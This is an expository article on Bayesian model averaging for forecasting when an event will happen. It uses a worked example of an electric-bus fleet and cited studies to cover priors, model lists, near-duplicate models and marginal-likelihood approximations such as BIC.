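# Model-averaged forecasts: combining candidate models by posterior probability to predict when an event will happen

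## What a forecast from one model leaves out

Forecasters often find that two or more models describe the past about equally well but predict quite different futures. Bayesian model averaging is a statistical method for combining the forecasts of such models. The forecaster calculates how probable each model is given the data, then weights its forecast by that probability. The method applies to any unknown quantity that has the same meaning in every model, including the date of a future event, such as when a disease will return or when a technology will reach a given level of use.

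Suppose a transport planner has counted the electric buses in a region every year for ten years. The fleet has grown from about 20 to about 300, and the planner wants to know when it will reach 900. Two curves fit the counts. One is exponential growth, 21 × e^(0.27t), and the other is growth that levels off at 1,000 buses, 1,000 / (1 + 49 × e^(−0.3t)), where t is the number of years since the first count.

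| Year | Exponential curve | Levelling-off curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 20 |
| 5 | 81 | 84 |
| 10 (latest count) | 312 | 291 |
| 15 | 1,205 | 648 |
| 20 | 4,649 | 892 |

The two curves never differ by more than 8 percent over the ten years of counts. If the yearly counts scatter around any smooth trend by about 10 percent, the planner has little reason to prefer either curve. Yet the exponential curve reaches 900 buses in year 13.9, and the levelling-off curve reaches it in year 20.3. If the target were 1,200 buses, the exponential curve would reach it in year 15, but the levelling-off curve would never reach it.

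### Structure, parameters and dates

The two curves differ in form, and each contains numbers that the planner had to estimate. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, separates these two parts by writing a model as a pair, M = (S, θ). S is the structure, here "exponential" or "levelling off", and θ (theta) stands for the parameters, which are its numerical values. Each structure has its own parameters. The exponential curve, for example, has no counterpart to the ceiling of 1,000 buses. From here on, a candidate model means one structure together with its unknown parameters.

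In Bayesian statistics, a forecaster describes her uncertainty about parameters with probability distributions. The prior distribution describes what she believes before using the data. For example, the planner might think from experience elsewhere that growth rates between 0.1 and 0.5 are plausible and that 0.2 is more likely than 0.5. The posterior distribution describes what she believes after using the data. Under Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of a parameter value is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under the model when the parameter has that value. The data therefore shift probability towards values that fit the counts well.

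For each possible set of parameter values, the model gives a distribution for the future quantity. The forecaster averages these distributions, weighting each by the posterior probability of its parameter values, to get the predictive distribution, which is the forecast. Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, point out that it summarises all the uncertainty about the future value conditional on the assumed model. It therefore leaves out uncertainty about whether that model is the right one.

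When the forecast concerns a date, the unknown quantity is the event time, T, which here is the time at which the fleet first reaches 900. T may be infinite, since the fleet may never get there. Two functions describe the distribution of an event time more conveniently than a list of dates. The first is the survival function, S(t), which is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. (This S is unrelated to Draper's S for structure.) The function starts at 1 and falls as time passes. If there is some chance that the event never happens, it levels off at that probability instead of reaching zero.

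The hazard is the rate at which the event happens at time t, given that it has not happened before. *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sroka, Lee and colleagues, 2006) gives the standard definition, f(t) / (1 − F(t)), where f is the probability density of the event time and F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by t. The denominator is the survival function, the probability that the event has not happened by t. If the hazard is a constant 0.1 per year, the chance that the event has not happened after ten years is e^(−1), or 37 percent. The density at year ten is only 0.037 per year, because the event will probably have happened earlier. If it has not, the hazard at year ten is still 0.1 per year. For the bus fleet, the hazard is close to zero now and climbs steeply as the count nears 900.

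### Three sources of uncertainty

The planner cannot name the exact date, partly because of chance within the model. Even if she knew that the exponential curve was right and knew both its parameters exactly, the yearly counts would still scatter around it. With growth of 31 percent a year, a scatter of 10 percent shifts the crossing by only four or five months. The same scatter matters much more on the levelling-off curve, which rises by only about 27 buses a year as it passes 900. At that point, 10 percent is 90 buses, more than three years' growth.

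Uncertainty about a model's parameters adds to the uncertainty about the date. If the exponential growth rate is 0.26 instead of 0.27, the fleet reaches 900 in year 14.5 instead of year 13.9. Lowering the ceiling of the levelling-off curve from 1,000 to 950 moves the date from year 20.3 to year 22.4, and with a ceiling of 890 the fleet never reaches 900. The ten years of counts are hardly enough to distinguish these three ceilings, because the curves stay within 4 percent of one another over that period.

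A forecast from one model also leaves out uncertainty about the model's structure. No exponential growth rate that fits the counts would delay the crossing until year 20, let alone prevent it. A planner who assumes exponential growth therefore rules out those outcomes, even though the counts give her no grounds to do so.

A forecaster who fits one curve and extends it with its best-fitting values allows only for chance. A proper predictive distribution also allows for uncertainty about the parameters, but a single model cannot allow for uncertainty about which model is right. More data may worsen the overconfidence, at least for a while. Further counts narrow the posterior distribution of the growth rate, so the forecast looks more precise whether or not the curve is right. Draper calls the usual result anticonservatism, meaning that forecasters discover in retrospect that their uncertainty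 bands were too narrow.

The opposite mistake is to draw both curves and report "between year 14 and year 20". That range reflects the disagreement between two best guesses but leaves out the randomness and the parameter uncertainty within each model. *The Evolution of Forecast Density Combinations in Economics* (Aastveit, Mitchell and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about surveys of economists, where disagreement between the forecasters is only one component of the uncertainty.

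The division between structure and parameters depends partly on how the forecaster writes the models. As the ceiling of the levelling-off curve rises without limit, the curve becomes exponential, so the planner could have written a single model with an unknown ceiling and let very high ceilings represent exponential growth. Draper acknowledges that a forecaster can often write the same model in more than one way. In any version, each serious possibility needs some probability. For forecasts that depend on outside inputs, such as oil price forecasts, Draper also counts uncertainty about the inputs separately and calls it scenario uncertainty.

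Sroka and colleagues describe a trial that followed 312 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease, between 1974 and 1984. Of the patients with complete records, 123 died and 181 were alive when observation ended. The candidate models predicted time to death and differed in which of 15 patient characteristics they used. A standard selection procedure, which starts with all the characteristics and removes the least useful one at a time, arrived at a model with six. This was also the most probable model, with a posterior probability of 17 percent. The model in a well-known textbook analysis of the same patients had 5 percent. A forecast from the most probable model alone leaves out alternatives that together held 83 percent of the probability. How much harm this does depends on how far their predicted survival times differ from those of the chosen model.

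### The averaging formula

The remedy is to treat the identity of the right model as one more unknown and to average over it, just as the forecaster already averages over parameters. Call the candidate models M₁, M₂ and so on up to M_K. Then

p(T | data) = Σₖ p(Mₖ | data) × p(T | Mₖ, data)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σₖ means "add up over all the candidates". The left-hand side is the model-averaged predictive distribution. The probability it gives to each possible date is a weighted average of the probabilities that the candidates give to that date. Each candidate's weight is its posterior model probability, which is the probability that it is the right one given the data.

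The last factor in the formula is itself an average. It is the predictive distribution of model k, with the uncertainty about that model's parameters already averaged in:

p(T | Mₖ, data) = ∫ p(T | θₖ, Mₖ, data) × p(θₖ | Mₖ, data) dθₖ

The forecast averages over parameters within each model and then over the models, so it includes all three sources of uncertainty. The first factor under the integral represents chance within a model, the second represents uncertainty about the parameters, and the weights p(Mₖ | data) represent structural uncertainty. Bayes' theorem gives the weights from each model's prior probability and how well it predicted the observed data.

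Averaging forecasts by posterior probability follows from the ordinary rules of probability. If exactly one of several possibilities holds, the probability of an event is the sum, over the possibilities, of the probability of each multiplied by the probability of the event given that one. The models' weights are probabilities only if one of the candidates is right, and few forecasters believe this literally. Steel (2017), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, prefers a looser reading, in which the prior probabilities express beliefs about which models would be "useful proxies for" the process that produced the data.

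The planner can use the same weights to average the models' survival functions, which give the probability that the fleet has not reached 900 buses by year t. Suppose the exponential model has a weight of 0.6 and gives a 90 percent chance of 900 buses by year 16, while the levelling-off model has a weight of 0.4 and gives a 5 percent chance. The averaged chance is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 56 percent. If the levelling-off model gives a 15 percent chance that the fleet never reaches 900, and the exponential model gives practically none, the averaged chance that it never does is 6 percent.

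Averaging the two models' distributions is different from averaging their dates. The weighted average of 13.9 and 20.3 is about 16.5, a year that is neither model's best guess. The averaged distribution may well have two peaks, one from each model, which a single date between them hides. If there is any chance that the event never happens, the average date is not finite. It is safer to report the probability that the event will have happened by each of several dates.

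### Choosing one model as a special case

Model selection means choosing one candidate and forecasting as if it were certainly right. In the formula, the chosen model M* gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0, so the sum reduces to p(T | M*, data). The planner who selects the exponential curve reports a 90 percent chance by year 16. If she had selected the other curve, she would have reported 5 percent from the same ten years of counts.

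Draper traces the fault to the prior probabilities. Acting as if the chosen structure were correct amounts to giving it all the prior probability from the start. Every other structure then starts at zero, and because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, no data can raise it. But the planner compared two curves before choosing, so the planner wasn't certain at the start which was right. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, describe searching for a structure, choosing one and then ignoring the search as standard statistical practice. They say it leads to over-confident inferences and to decisions that are riskier than people think.

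Selecting one model does no damage when its posterior probability is close to 1 or when all the candidates lead to similar dates, because averaging would give nearly the same forecast. Steel adds that selection may be the appropriate strategy when the question is which model is true and the set of candidates is known to contain the true one. A question about a date is different, because the year the fleet reaches 900 means the same thing under both curves. The planner therefore has no reason to make her answer depend on only one of them.

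### Origins

Model averaging was proposed long before most of its calculations were practical. In 1965 Harry Roberts proposed a distribution that combined the views of two experts, which *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes as essentially a weighted average of the posterior distributions of two models. Edward Leamer set out the general framework in his 1978 book *Specification Searches*, but for years afterwards, according to *Bayesian model averaging* (Fragoso and Louzada Neto, 2015), statisticians could calculate most of the necessary quantities only for linear models with very particular priors. In 1987 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, a note in which Draper, Hodges, Leamer and two colleagues advocated a Bayesian treatment of model uncertainty. Draper's 1995 paper developed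 the argument at length, as faster computers and new simulation methods were making the calculations routine. The 1999 article by Hoeting, Madigan, Adrian Raftery and Chris Volinsky was a tutorial with worked examples and a catalogue of software. Fragoso and Louzada Neto found 587 journal articles that explicitly used the method between 1996 and 2014.

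## Choosing the candidate models and their prior probabilities

The forecaster has to supply the averaging formula with a list of candidate models and a prior probability for each. Leaving a model off the list gives it a prior probability of zero, which no data can raise. But a model that starts at 1 percent rises to 91 percent if the data are a thousand times as probable under it as under the other models.

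The British statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised giving probability zero only to what is logically impossible. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Leaving a model off the list amounts to giving it a prior probability of zero. The researcher is then, as Steel puts it, "blind to any insights" that the model might have offered.

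Draper describes a 1980 study in which a working group at Stanford University forecast oil prices using ten economic models under 12 scenarios for supply, demand and growth. Under the scenario that the group regarded as a plausible middle case, the models' average forecast for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, with a 90 percent range across models of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Anyone who relied on the middle scenario alone gave zero probability to the other 11, one of which was rather like what happened. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies invested $500 billion in the early 1980s based on such forecasts.

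### Why the list cannot contain everything

Draper shows that we cannot obey Cromwell's rule by including every possible model and using the data to choose among them, even for ten yes-or-no observations. A model of ten such outcomes assigns a probability to each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences. These probabilities must add up to 1, which leaves 1,023 numbers to estimate from ten observations. Collecting more data makes the problem harder, because each new observation doubles the number of sequences. With 20 observations, there are more than a million numbers to estimate. Under a standard assumption, that the outcomes are independent and each has the same chance of being "yes", there is only one number to estimate.

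Without some such assumption to connect past outcomes to future ones, a forecaster can't learn about the future from what she observes. Suppose she spreads her prior evenly over all possible models of eleven yes-or-no outcomes, which makes all 2,048 sequences equally probable. After she observes ten yeses in a row, her probability of an eleventh is still one half. If she had instead assumed that the outcomes were independent, with the same unknown chance of a yes and a uniform prior over that chance, her probability would now be 11/12.

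Every forecaster therefore gives zero probability to most possible models, so no one can fully follow Cromwell's rule. Draper compromises by starting with one plausible structure and adding models that differ from it in the ways that matter most.

### Which models to add

Draper proposes adding a structure to the list if it would have high posterior probability once included and its predictions differ substantially from those of the structures already there. Draper calls this "staking out the corners in model space", a phrase from earlier work with colleagues.

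The planner who wants to know when the bus fleet will reach 900 can apply both conditions to her own list. Straight-line growth from 20 buses to 300 would put the date near year 31, far from the other forecasts. But it implies 160 buses in year 5, about twice the actual number, so it would have almost no posterior probability. An exponential curve with a slightly different pattern of yearly scatter would fit well but give almost the same date as the exponential curve she already has. Neither model is worth adding. The levelling-off curve belongs on the list because it fits the counts and moves the date by more than six years.

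The planner cannot use the counts to choose between models that differ only in their predictions for future years. Suppose a subsidy might end in year 11 and halt the growth. A model with that break fits the first ten years exactly as well as the exponential curve, so the ratio of the two models' probabilities stays at its prior value, which she has to set from what she knows about the subsidy.

Draper's analysis of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch in January 1986, compared six models of how likely the rubber seals in the booster rockets were to erode at 31°F, the temperature forecast for the launch. No shuttle had flown below 53°F. Five of the models let temperature affect erosion in different ways, and they fitted the earlier flights almost identically. At 31°F, however, their average probabilities of erosion ranged from 0.54 to 0.97. The sixth assumed that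 temperature had no effect, a view that some people involved in the launch decision had favoured, and it put the probability at 0.05. Because Draper included this model, with the same prior probability as the others, the data could lower its probability, which fell to half a percent.

A short list of candidate models can cover a wide range of estimates. Steel describes a study of whether capital punishment deters murder that varied four features of the analysis, such as the form of the regression and the treatment of states with no murders. The 20 resulting models gave estimates ranging from 63.6 net lives lost per execution to 20.9 saved. However, posterior probabilities can be unstable when the models are so widely separated.

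Long lists have a different drawback. *Bayesian inference over model-spaces increases the accuracy of model comparison* (2019) describes "model dilution", in which every model's posterior probability, including the best model's, falls as the list grows. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to identify the true model, but it matters less to a forecaster, because ten sensible models that share the probability and predict similar dates still produce a sensible forecast. The forecast gets worse when the added models are implausible or repeat one another.

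### One flexible family instead of a list

A forecaster can sometimes replace the list of candidates with a single larger model that contains them as special cases. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) describes this as the ideal, and Draper also often prefers it, because a continuous family includes the possibilities between the listed models. For the planner, the larger model is a levelling-off curve with an unknown ceiling, which is close to exponential growth when the ceiling is very high.

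She still has to decide how probable each kind of growth is, but she now does so implicitly when she chooses the prior for the ceiling. If she spreads that prior evenly between 900 and 100,000 buses, she gives 99 percent of the probability to ceilings above about 1,900. This strongly favours something close to exponential growth, even though she may intend the even spread to express ignorance.

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when a trial has followed patients for five years and a health service wants to know how long they will live. A common approach fits several standard survival curves and extends them. Jackson (2023), in *survextrap*, objects that researchers usually choose these curves for mathematical convenience, and that a good fit to the trial is a weak guide to the long term. Jackson's software models the hazard, here the rate of death among those still alive, as one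 flexible curve:

h(t) = η × Σᵢ pᵢ bᵢ(t)

Each bᵢ(t) is a smooth hump over part of the time axis, except the last, which levels off and stays flat. The weights pᵢ sum to 1 and determine the shape of the curve, while η (eta) sets its overall height. The positions of the humps depend on points in time called knots. The prior favours a constant hazard and lets the curve bend only as far as the data require. After the last knot the hazard is constant, so a user who thinks it may change after the trial has to place knots in that later period.

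Expert opinion can enter the model as if it were data. Suppose an expert's beliefs about the chance of surviving from year 5 to year 10 follow a beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions, with parameters 6 and 4. The model treats these beliefs as an observation of ten people, six of whom survived.

Timmins, Torabi and colleagues (2025), including Jackson, tested the software on 1,000 simulated trials in *A simulation and case study to evaluate the extrapolation performance*. Each trial had 400 patients and five years of follow-up. They used the software to estimate average survival over 40 years in the control group, which they modelled on cancer patients given radiotherapy alone. The true average was 6.21 years.

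| Data and knots | Average error (years) | 95% intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only, no knots after the trial | −1.19 | 77% |
| Trial only, knots up to year 25 | −0.96 | 99% |
| Trial plus accurate long-term data | −0.02 | 94% |
| Trial plus long-term data with death rates 20% too high | −0.54 | 74% |

Adding knots turned an overconfident forecast into an underconfident one and removed little of the error, whereas using accurate long-term data removed nearly all of it. The flexible curve's wide uncertainty did correctly indicate that the trial data were not enough to settle the question.

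Timmins and colleagues argue against averaging a list of standard curves because none of them may describe the whole hazard well and the right weights are unclear. Their simulation compared only versions of survextrap, using a single pattern of survival, so it does not show whether survextrap forecasts better than an averaged list. For the bus fleet, a smooth curve with no mechanism behind it would represent the planner's uncertainty but leave out anything she knows about why fleets stop growing, which a list of models can represent directly. Records from regions whose fleets have already matured would be the equivalent of long-term data.

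### Setting the prior probabilities

A forecaster must divide the prior probability among the candidate models. Many give each model equal weight. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) describes this as reasonable when little is known in advance, and traces it to John Maynard Keynes's principle of indifference. The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys held instead that simpler laws deserve higher prior probabilities. Following Jeffreys penalises complexity twice, because a needlessly flexible model also tends to give the observed data a lower probability.

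Equal weights favour some model sizes over others when the models are combinations of optional ingredients. In the liver disease trial, the candidates differed in which of 15 patient characteristics they used, giving 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible models. About 70 percent of these use between six and nine characteristics, because there are more ways to choose that many. Equal weights therefore give less than 2 percent of the prior to models with three characteristics or fewer. *On the Choice of Model Space Priors and Multiplicity Control* (2025) warns that this prior can favour large models even when the number of possible ingredients is moderate. One alternative that Steel discusses treats the chance of including each characteristic as unknown. If that chance has a uniform prior, every model size gets the same total probability, and models with three characteristics or fewer get 25 percent.

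The prior weights can also be based on past forecasting performance. In Draper's "retrospective calibration", the forecaster picks several past dates, forecasts what came next using only the data from before each date, and adjusts the prior weights until the forecasts' stated uncertainty matches their errors. This requires a long record. The bus planner would learn little from her own ten counts, because her two curves barely differ over that period. She would also be using the same counts twice, first to set the prior and then to update it, and Steel notes that Bayesian principles require a strict separation between the information used for each. Setting the prior from other regions' records would avoid this double use.

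Forecasters can also use judgement to set the prior probabilities. For the oil forecasts, Draper gave the middle scenario a probability of 0.32 and each of the others 0.08 or 0.04, depending on how many unusual conditions had to occur together. The ten economic models had equal weights. After an allowance for random error, the 90 percent range for 1986 widened to between $20 and $92. The actual price of $13 was still just below the 1st percentile, which was $14. Draper reached similar conclusions with the middle scenario at 0.2 and at 0.49, so including the other scenarios mattered more here than their exact probabilities.

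When there is no record and little expertise, Draper suggests starting with equal weights and calculating the forecast for several imaginary datasets. If the forecast looks absurdly confident for some of them, the forecaster changes the weights before using the real data.

### Near-copies

With equal weights, the prior probability of a hypothesis also depends on how many versions of it the forecaster lists. Suppose the planner gives her exponential and levelling-off models a prior probability of 1/2 each. A colleague then proposes a second exponential model that differs only in a detail of the yearly scatter. If the planner adds it and weights all three models equally, the prior probability of exponential growth rises from 1/2 to 2/3 without any new evidence. With ten exponential models and one levelling-off model, it would be 10/11.

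The forecast also changes. As before, suppose the exponential-growth model gives a 90 percent chance of reaching 900 buses by year 16, the levelling-off model gives a 5 percent chance, and the counts are equally probable under both.

| Prior weights | Exponential | Near-copy | Levelling-off | Chance of 900 buses by year 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, equal | 1/2 | – | 1/2 | 47.5% |
| Three models, equal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 61.7% |
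| Three models, split by family | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 47.5% |

In the last row, the planner corrects this by dividing the probability first between families of models and then among the members of each family. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) describes the same procedure for clusters of redundant models. Steel reports that economists have used priors of this kind to give equal weight to theories of growth instead of to individual models.

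If the families are not obvious, a forecaster can set the priors by measuring how different the models are. George (2010), in *Dilution Priors*, suggests making each model's prior proportional to the sum of its distances from all the others. Three equally distant models get 1/3 each. If two of them then become identical, those two get 1/4 each and the third gets 1/2. On longer lists, this only partly corrects for duplicates. If a list has eight copies of one model and one copy each of two others, and the three distinct models are equally far apart, the eight copies together get 47 percent, compared with 80 percent under equal weights and 33 percent under a split by family.

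Deciding which models count as copies takes judgement. Hoeting and colleagues, replying to George in 1999, pointed out that two highly correlated predictors may affect an outcome through quite different mechanisms, in which case the models that use them are separate hypotheses. For event times, the decision also depends on how the distance between models is measured. One of George's suggestions is to compare the probabilities that models assign to the observed data. The planner's two curves would be similar by that measure, although their predicted dates are years apart. She should instead group her models by mechanism or by the dates they predict.

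### The model nobody listed

Even a careful list of models can omit what actually happens. Draper asks how much probability an oil forecaster should have given, several years beforehand, to something like the 1973 embargo, when oil-producing countries cut off supplies. Draper sees no way to decide how much probability to reserve for a category called "other" or how to spread it over the possible outcomes, and concludes that the problem "has no solution". This is because every forecast assumes that the unknown quantities resemble the known ones in some respect. "Other" doesn't specify that respect, so it defines neither a probability for the past data, which Bayes' theorem needs to update the category's weight, nor a distribution for the future date.

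A forecaster can still work out how much an omission might matter. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

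Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is, if anything, optimistic. They cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

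The correction matters most for probabilities close to 0 or 1. In the middle of the range, a small chance of error might change 10 percent to 10.001 percent. Forecasts of dates often include extreme probabilities, such as the chance that an event happens next year or never happens.

For the planner, A means that at least one of her candidates is adequate for predicting the date. If she gives A a probability of 0.9, she can bound her forecasts without estimating P(X | not A), because it must lie between 0 and 1. The 56 percent chance of reaching 900 buses by year 16, from her earlier weights of 0.6 and 0.4, becomes a range from 50 to 60 percent. The 6 percent chance that the fleet never gets there becomes a range from 5 to 15 percent. She doesn't have to decide where to put the probability of "other", but she still has to judge how large it is.

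## Calculating posterior model probabilities

The forecaster now has a list of candidate models and a prior probability for each, and she can update those probabilities with the data. The probability that model k is right and also produces the observed data is p(Mₖ) × p(data | Mₖ). If exactly one candidate is right, adding these products over all the candidates gives the total probability of the data. Each model's posterior probability is its share of that total:

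p(Mₖ | data) = p(data | Mₖ) × p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(data | Mⱼ) × p(Mⱼ)

The factor p(data | Mₖ) is the model's marginal likelihood. When the forecaster compares two models, the denominator cancels:

p(M₁ | data) / p(M₂ | data) = [p(data | M₁) / p(data | M₂)] × [p(M₁) / p(M₂)]

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, and it converts their prior odds into posterior odds. For example, equal prior probabilities and a Bayes factor of 1.5 give the bus planner's earlier weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

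Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, suggest reading a Bayes factor below 3 as "not worth more than a bare mention", 3 to 20 as positive evidence, 20 to 150 as strong and anything higher as very strong. The planner's counts give a Bayes factor in the lowest band. Even if every count lay exactly on her exponential curve, with an assumed yearly scatter of 10 percent, the counts would be less than twice as probable under that curve as under the levelling-off curve. A forecaster who averages models doesn't need the bands, because she uses the Bayes factor itself.

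### The marginal likelihood as a forecasting score

A model with unknown parameters gives the data a different probability for each set of parameter values. The marginal likelihood averages these probabilities over the prior distribution:

p(data | Mₖ) = ∫ p(data | θₖ, Mₖ) × p(θₖ | Mₖ) dθₖ

Because the average uses the prior and not the posterior, it is the probability that the model gave to the data before seeing any of them. The forecaster can also split it into a series of forecasts, one for each observation:

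p(y₁, …, yₙ | M) = p(y₁ | M) × p(y₂ | y₁, M) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, M)

Each factor is the model's forecast of the next observation, with its parameters updated on the earlier ones. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the model's log scores, where a log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast assigned to what happened. As Kass and Raftery point out, the logarithm of the Bayes factor is therefore the difference between two models' total log scores, and this interpretation does not require either model to be true.

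Suppose a forecaster has ten yes-or-no outcomes and two models. One fixes the chance of a yes at 1/2. The other treats the chance as unknown, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. If all ten outcomes are yes, the second model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, up to 10/11, and the product of these probabilities is 1/11. If the outcomes alternate between yes and no, the second model's probabilities begin 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, and the product of all ten is much smaller.

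| Outcomes | Marginal likelihood, chance fixed at 1/2 | Marginal likelihood, unknown chance | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten yeses | 1/1,024 | 1/11 | 93 for the unknown chance |
| Five yeses and five noes, alternating | 1/1,024 | 1/2,772 | 2.7 for the fixed chance |

The two models' best fits to the alternating outcomes are equally good, because the flexible model can also set the chance to 1/2. The flexible model scores worse because it spread its probability over many other possibilities. Each model's probabilities for the 1,024 possible sequences must sum to 1, and the flexible model gave 1/11 to ten yeses alone. Hu and McEwen (2026), in *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison*, call this penalty an automatic Occam's razor. It is automatic because it follows from scoring forecasts that the model made in advance.

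### How the parameter priors affect the weights

The size of the penalty depends on how widely the prior spreads a parameter. Suppose the planner considers a variant of exponential growth in which a one-off grant in year 5 multiplied the fleet by e^δ. The counts favour δ = 0.185, a jump of 20 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.12. At that value they are 3.3 times as probable as with no jump. When the data determine a single parameter well, as here,

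marginal likelihood ≈ likelihood at the best value × (effective width of the likelihood's peak / width of the prior)

The effective width of a bell-shaped peak is about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.30 here. If the planner's prior for δ is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, its width is 1, and the Bayes factor for a jump is about 3.3 × 0.30, or 1. With equal prior probabilities, each model has a weight of 0.50.

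Suppose she chooses a uniform prior from −5 to 5 because she wants to assume less about the jump. The prior is ten times as wide, so it is a tenth as high around 0.185, and the Bayes factor falls to 0.1. The jump model's weight drops to 0.1/1.1, or 0.09. The jump model's forecast hardly changes, because more than 99 percent of the posterior for δ lies between −0.5 and 0.5 under either prior. But the averaged forecast can still change a lot if the models disagree. If one model gave a 90 percent chance of 900 buses by year 16 and a second gave 5 percent, cutting the second model's weight from 0.50 to 0.09 would raise the averaged chance from 47.5 to 82 percent.

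Steel gives an exact formula for linear regression that shows the same effect. For a model with k explanatory variables fitted to n observations,

p(data | M) ∝ (1 + g)^((n − 1 − k)/2) × [1 + g(1 − R²)]^(−(n − 1)/2)

R² is the share of the variation that the model explains, and the square root of g sets the width of the prior for the coefficients. When g is large, the marginal likelihood is roughly proportional to g^(−k/2), where k is the number of coefficients. Making the priors ten times as wide multiplies g by 100 and divides the marginal likelihood by about 10 for every coefficient. The marginal likelihood of a model with three extra coefficients therefore falls by a factor of about 1,000 relative to that of the smaller model.

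Steel also stresses that this sensitivity does not vanish as the sample grows, whereas parameter estimates within a model usually depend less and less on the prior. As the planner collects more counts, the peak of the likelihood around the true δ becomes narrower. Both priors are flat across the peak, and one is still ten times as high as the other, so the ratio of their marginal likelihoods remains 10. More data may make the Bayes factor so large that a factor of 10 no longer matters, but not when the models fit the past about equally well, which is the usual reason for averaging them.

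A prior can be so wide that the calculation breaks down. As its width goes to infinity, the model's marginal likelihood goes to zero, however well the model fits. Some analysts use "improper" priors, which spread an equal density over an unlimited range and do not add up to 1. Multiplying such a prior by a constant leaves the parameter's posterior unchanged but multiplies the marginal likelihood by that constant, so the weights are arbitrary. Steel notes that improper priors are still safe for parameters that all the candidates share, such as the size of the random scatter, because the constant cancels.

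*Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance* (2025), which examines how astronomers use Bayes factors to study planets around other stars, describes an analysis in which changing the prior left the posterior distributions "largely identical" but sharply reduced the Bayes factor, to 9.89.

The ceiling of the levelling-off curve causes a different problem, because the counts set no upper limit on it. If the planner extends the ceiling's prior from 900–2,000 buses to 900–20,000, the marginal likelihood barely changes, since all of these curves fit about equally well, but the forecast moves much closer to exponential growth. If she extends the prior downwards to include ceilings of 200 buses, which the counts rule out, the model's weight falls. *ELISA* (2026), which describes software for analysing X-ray and gamma-ray observations, warns about such parameters. Its example is a cutoff energy far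 above the observed range, where the assumed prior can influence the Bayes factor more than the data do.

The planner can judge a parameter prior by what it implies for the counts. A δ between −0.5 and 0.5 means the grant cut the fleet by up to 39 percent or raised it by up to 65 percent. A δ of 5 means the fleet grew 148-fold in one step, so the wider prior is not neutral. She can then recalculate the weights with two or three other defensible priors and report how much the forecast changes. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) explains that this takes a lot of computation for complex models, because each new setting of the prior normally means fitting the whole model again. Stacking does not need marginal likelihoods, because it chooses the weights by performance on held-out data.

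### Exact formulas and approximations

The forecaster can solve the integral exactly for a few kinds of model, as in the yes-or-no example and Steel's regression formula. Both rely on conjugate priors, which combine with the likelihood to give a posterior of the same mathematical form as the prior. Regression applies to the planner's exponential model because the logarithm of an exponentially growing count follows a straight line. It does not apply to the levelling-off curve, because the ceiling enters its formula in a more complicated way, so the planner needs another method for at least one of her two models.

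Laplace's method replaces the likelihood times the prior with a bell-shaped curve that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The area under such a curve has a simple formula:

p(data | M) ≈ (2π)^(d/2) × |Σ|^(1/2) × p(data | θ̃, M) × p(θ̃ | M)

Here θ̃ is the most probable set of parameter values, d is the number of parameters, and Σ is a matrix that describes the width of the peak in each direction. The method needs only an optimiser and the curvature at the peak, and its relative error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. As a rough guide, Kass and Raftery suggest that samples smaller than 5d are worrying and samples larger than 20d are usually enough if the forecaster has written the parameters in a sensible form. The levelling-off model has four parameters (starting level, growth rate, ceiling and scatter), so by this guide the planner needs at least 20 counts and preferably 80, but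 she has about ten. Her posterior for the ceiling also has a long tail towards high values, which a symmetrical bell curve cannot reproduce.

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, simplifies the calculation further by dropping every term that does not grow with the sample:

BIC = −2 log L̂ + d log n, and log p(data | M) ≈ −BIC/2

L̂ is the maximum value of the likelihood. The forecaster needs no explicit prior for the parameters, and most statistical software reports the other quantities needed. Suppose the levelling-off curve fits ten counts slightly better than the exponential curve, and the planner gives the two curves equal prior probabilities.

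| | Exponential | Levelling-off |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 | 4 |
| Maximum log-likelihood | −40.0 | −39.0 |
| BIC | 86.9 | 87.2 |
| Posterior model probability | 0.54 | 0.46 |

At their best fits, the levelling-off curve makes the data e¹, or 2.7, times as probable as the exponential curve does. Dividing by √10, or 3.2, to penalise its extra parameter gives a Bayes factor of 0.86 for the levelling-off curve, which slightly favours the exponential curve.

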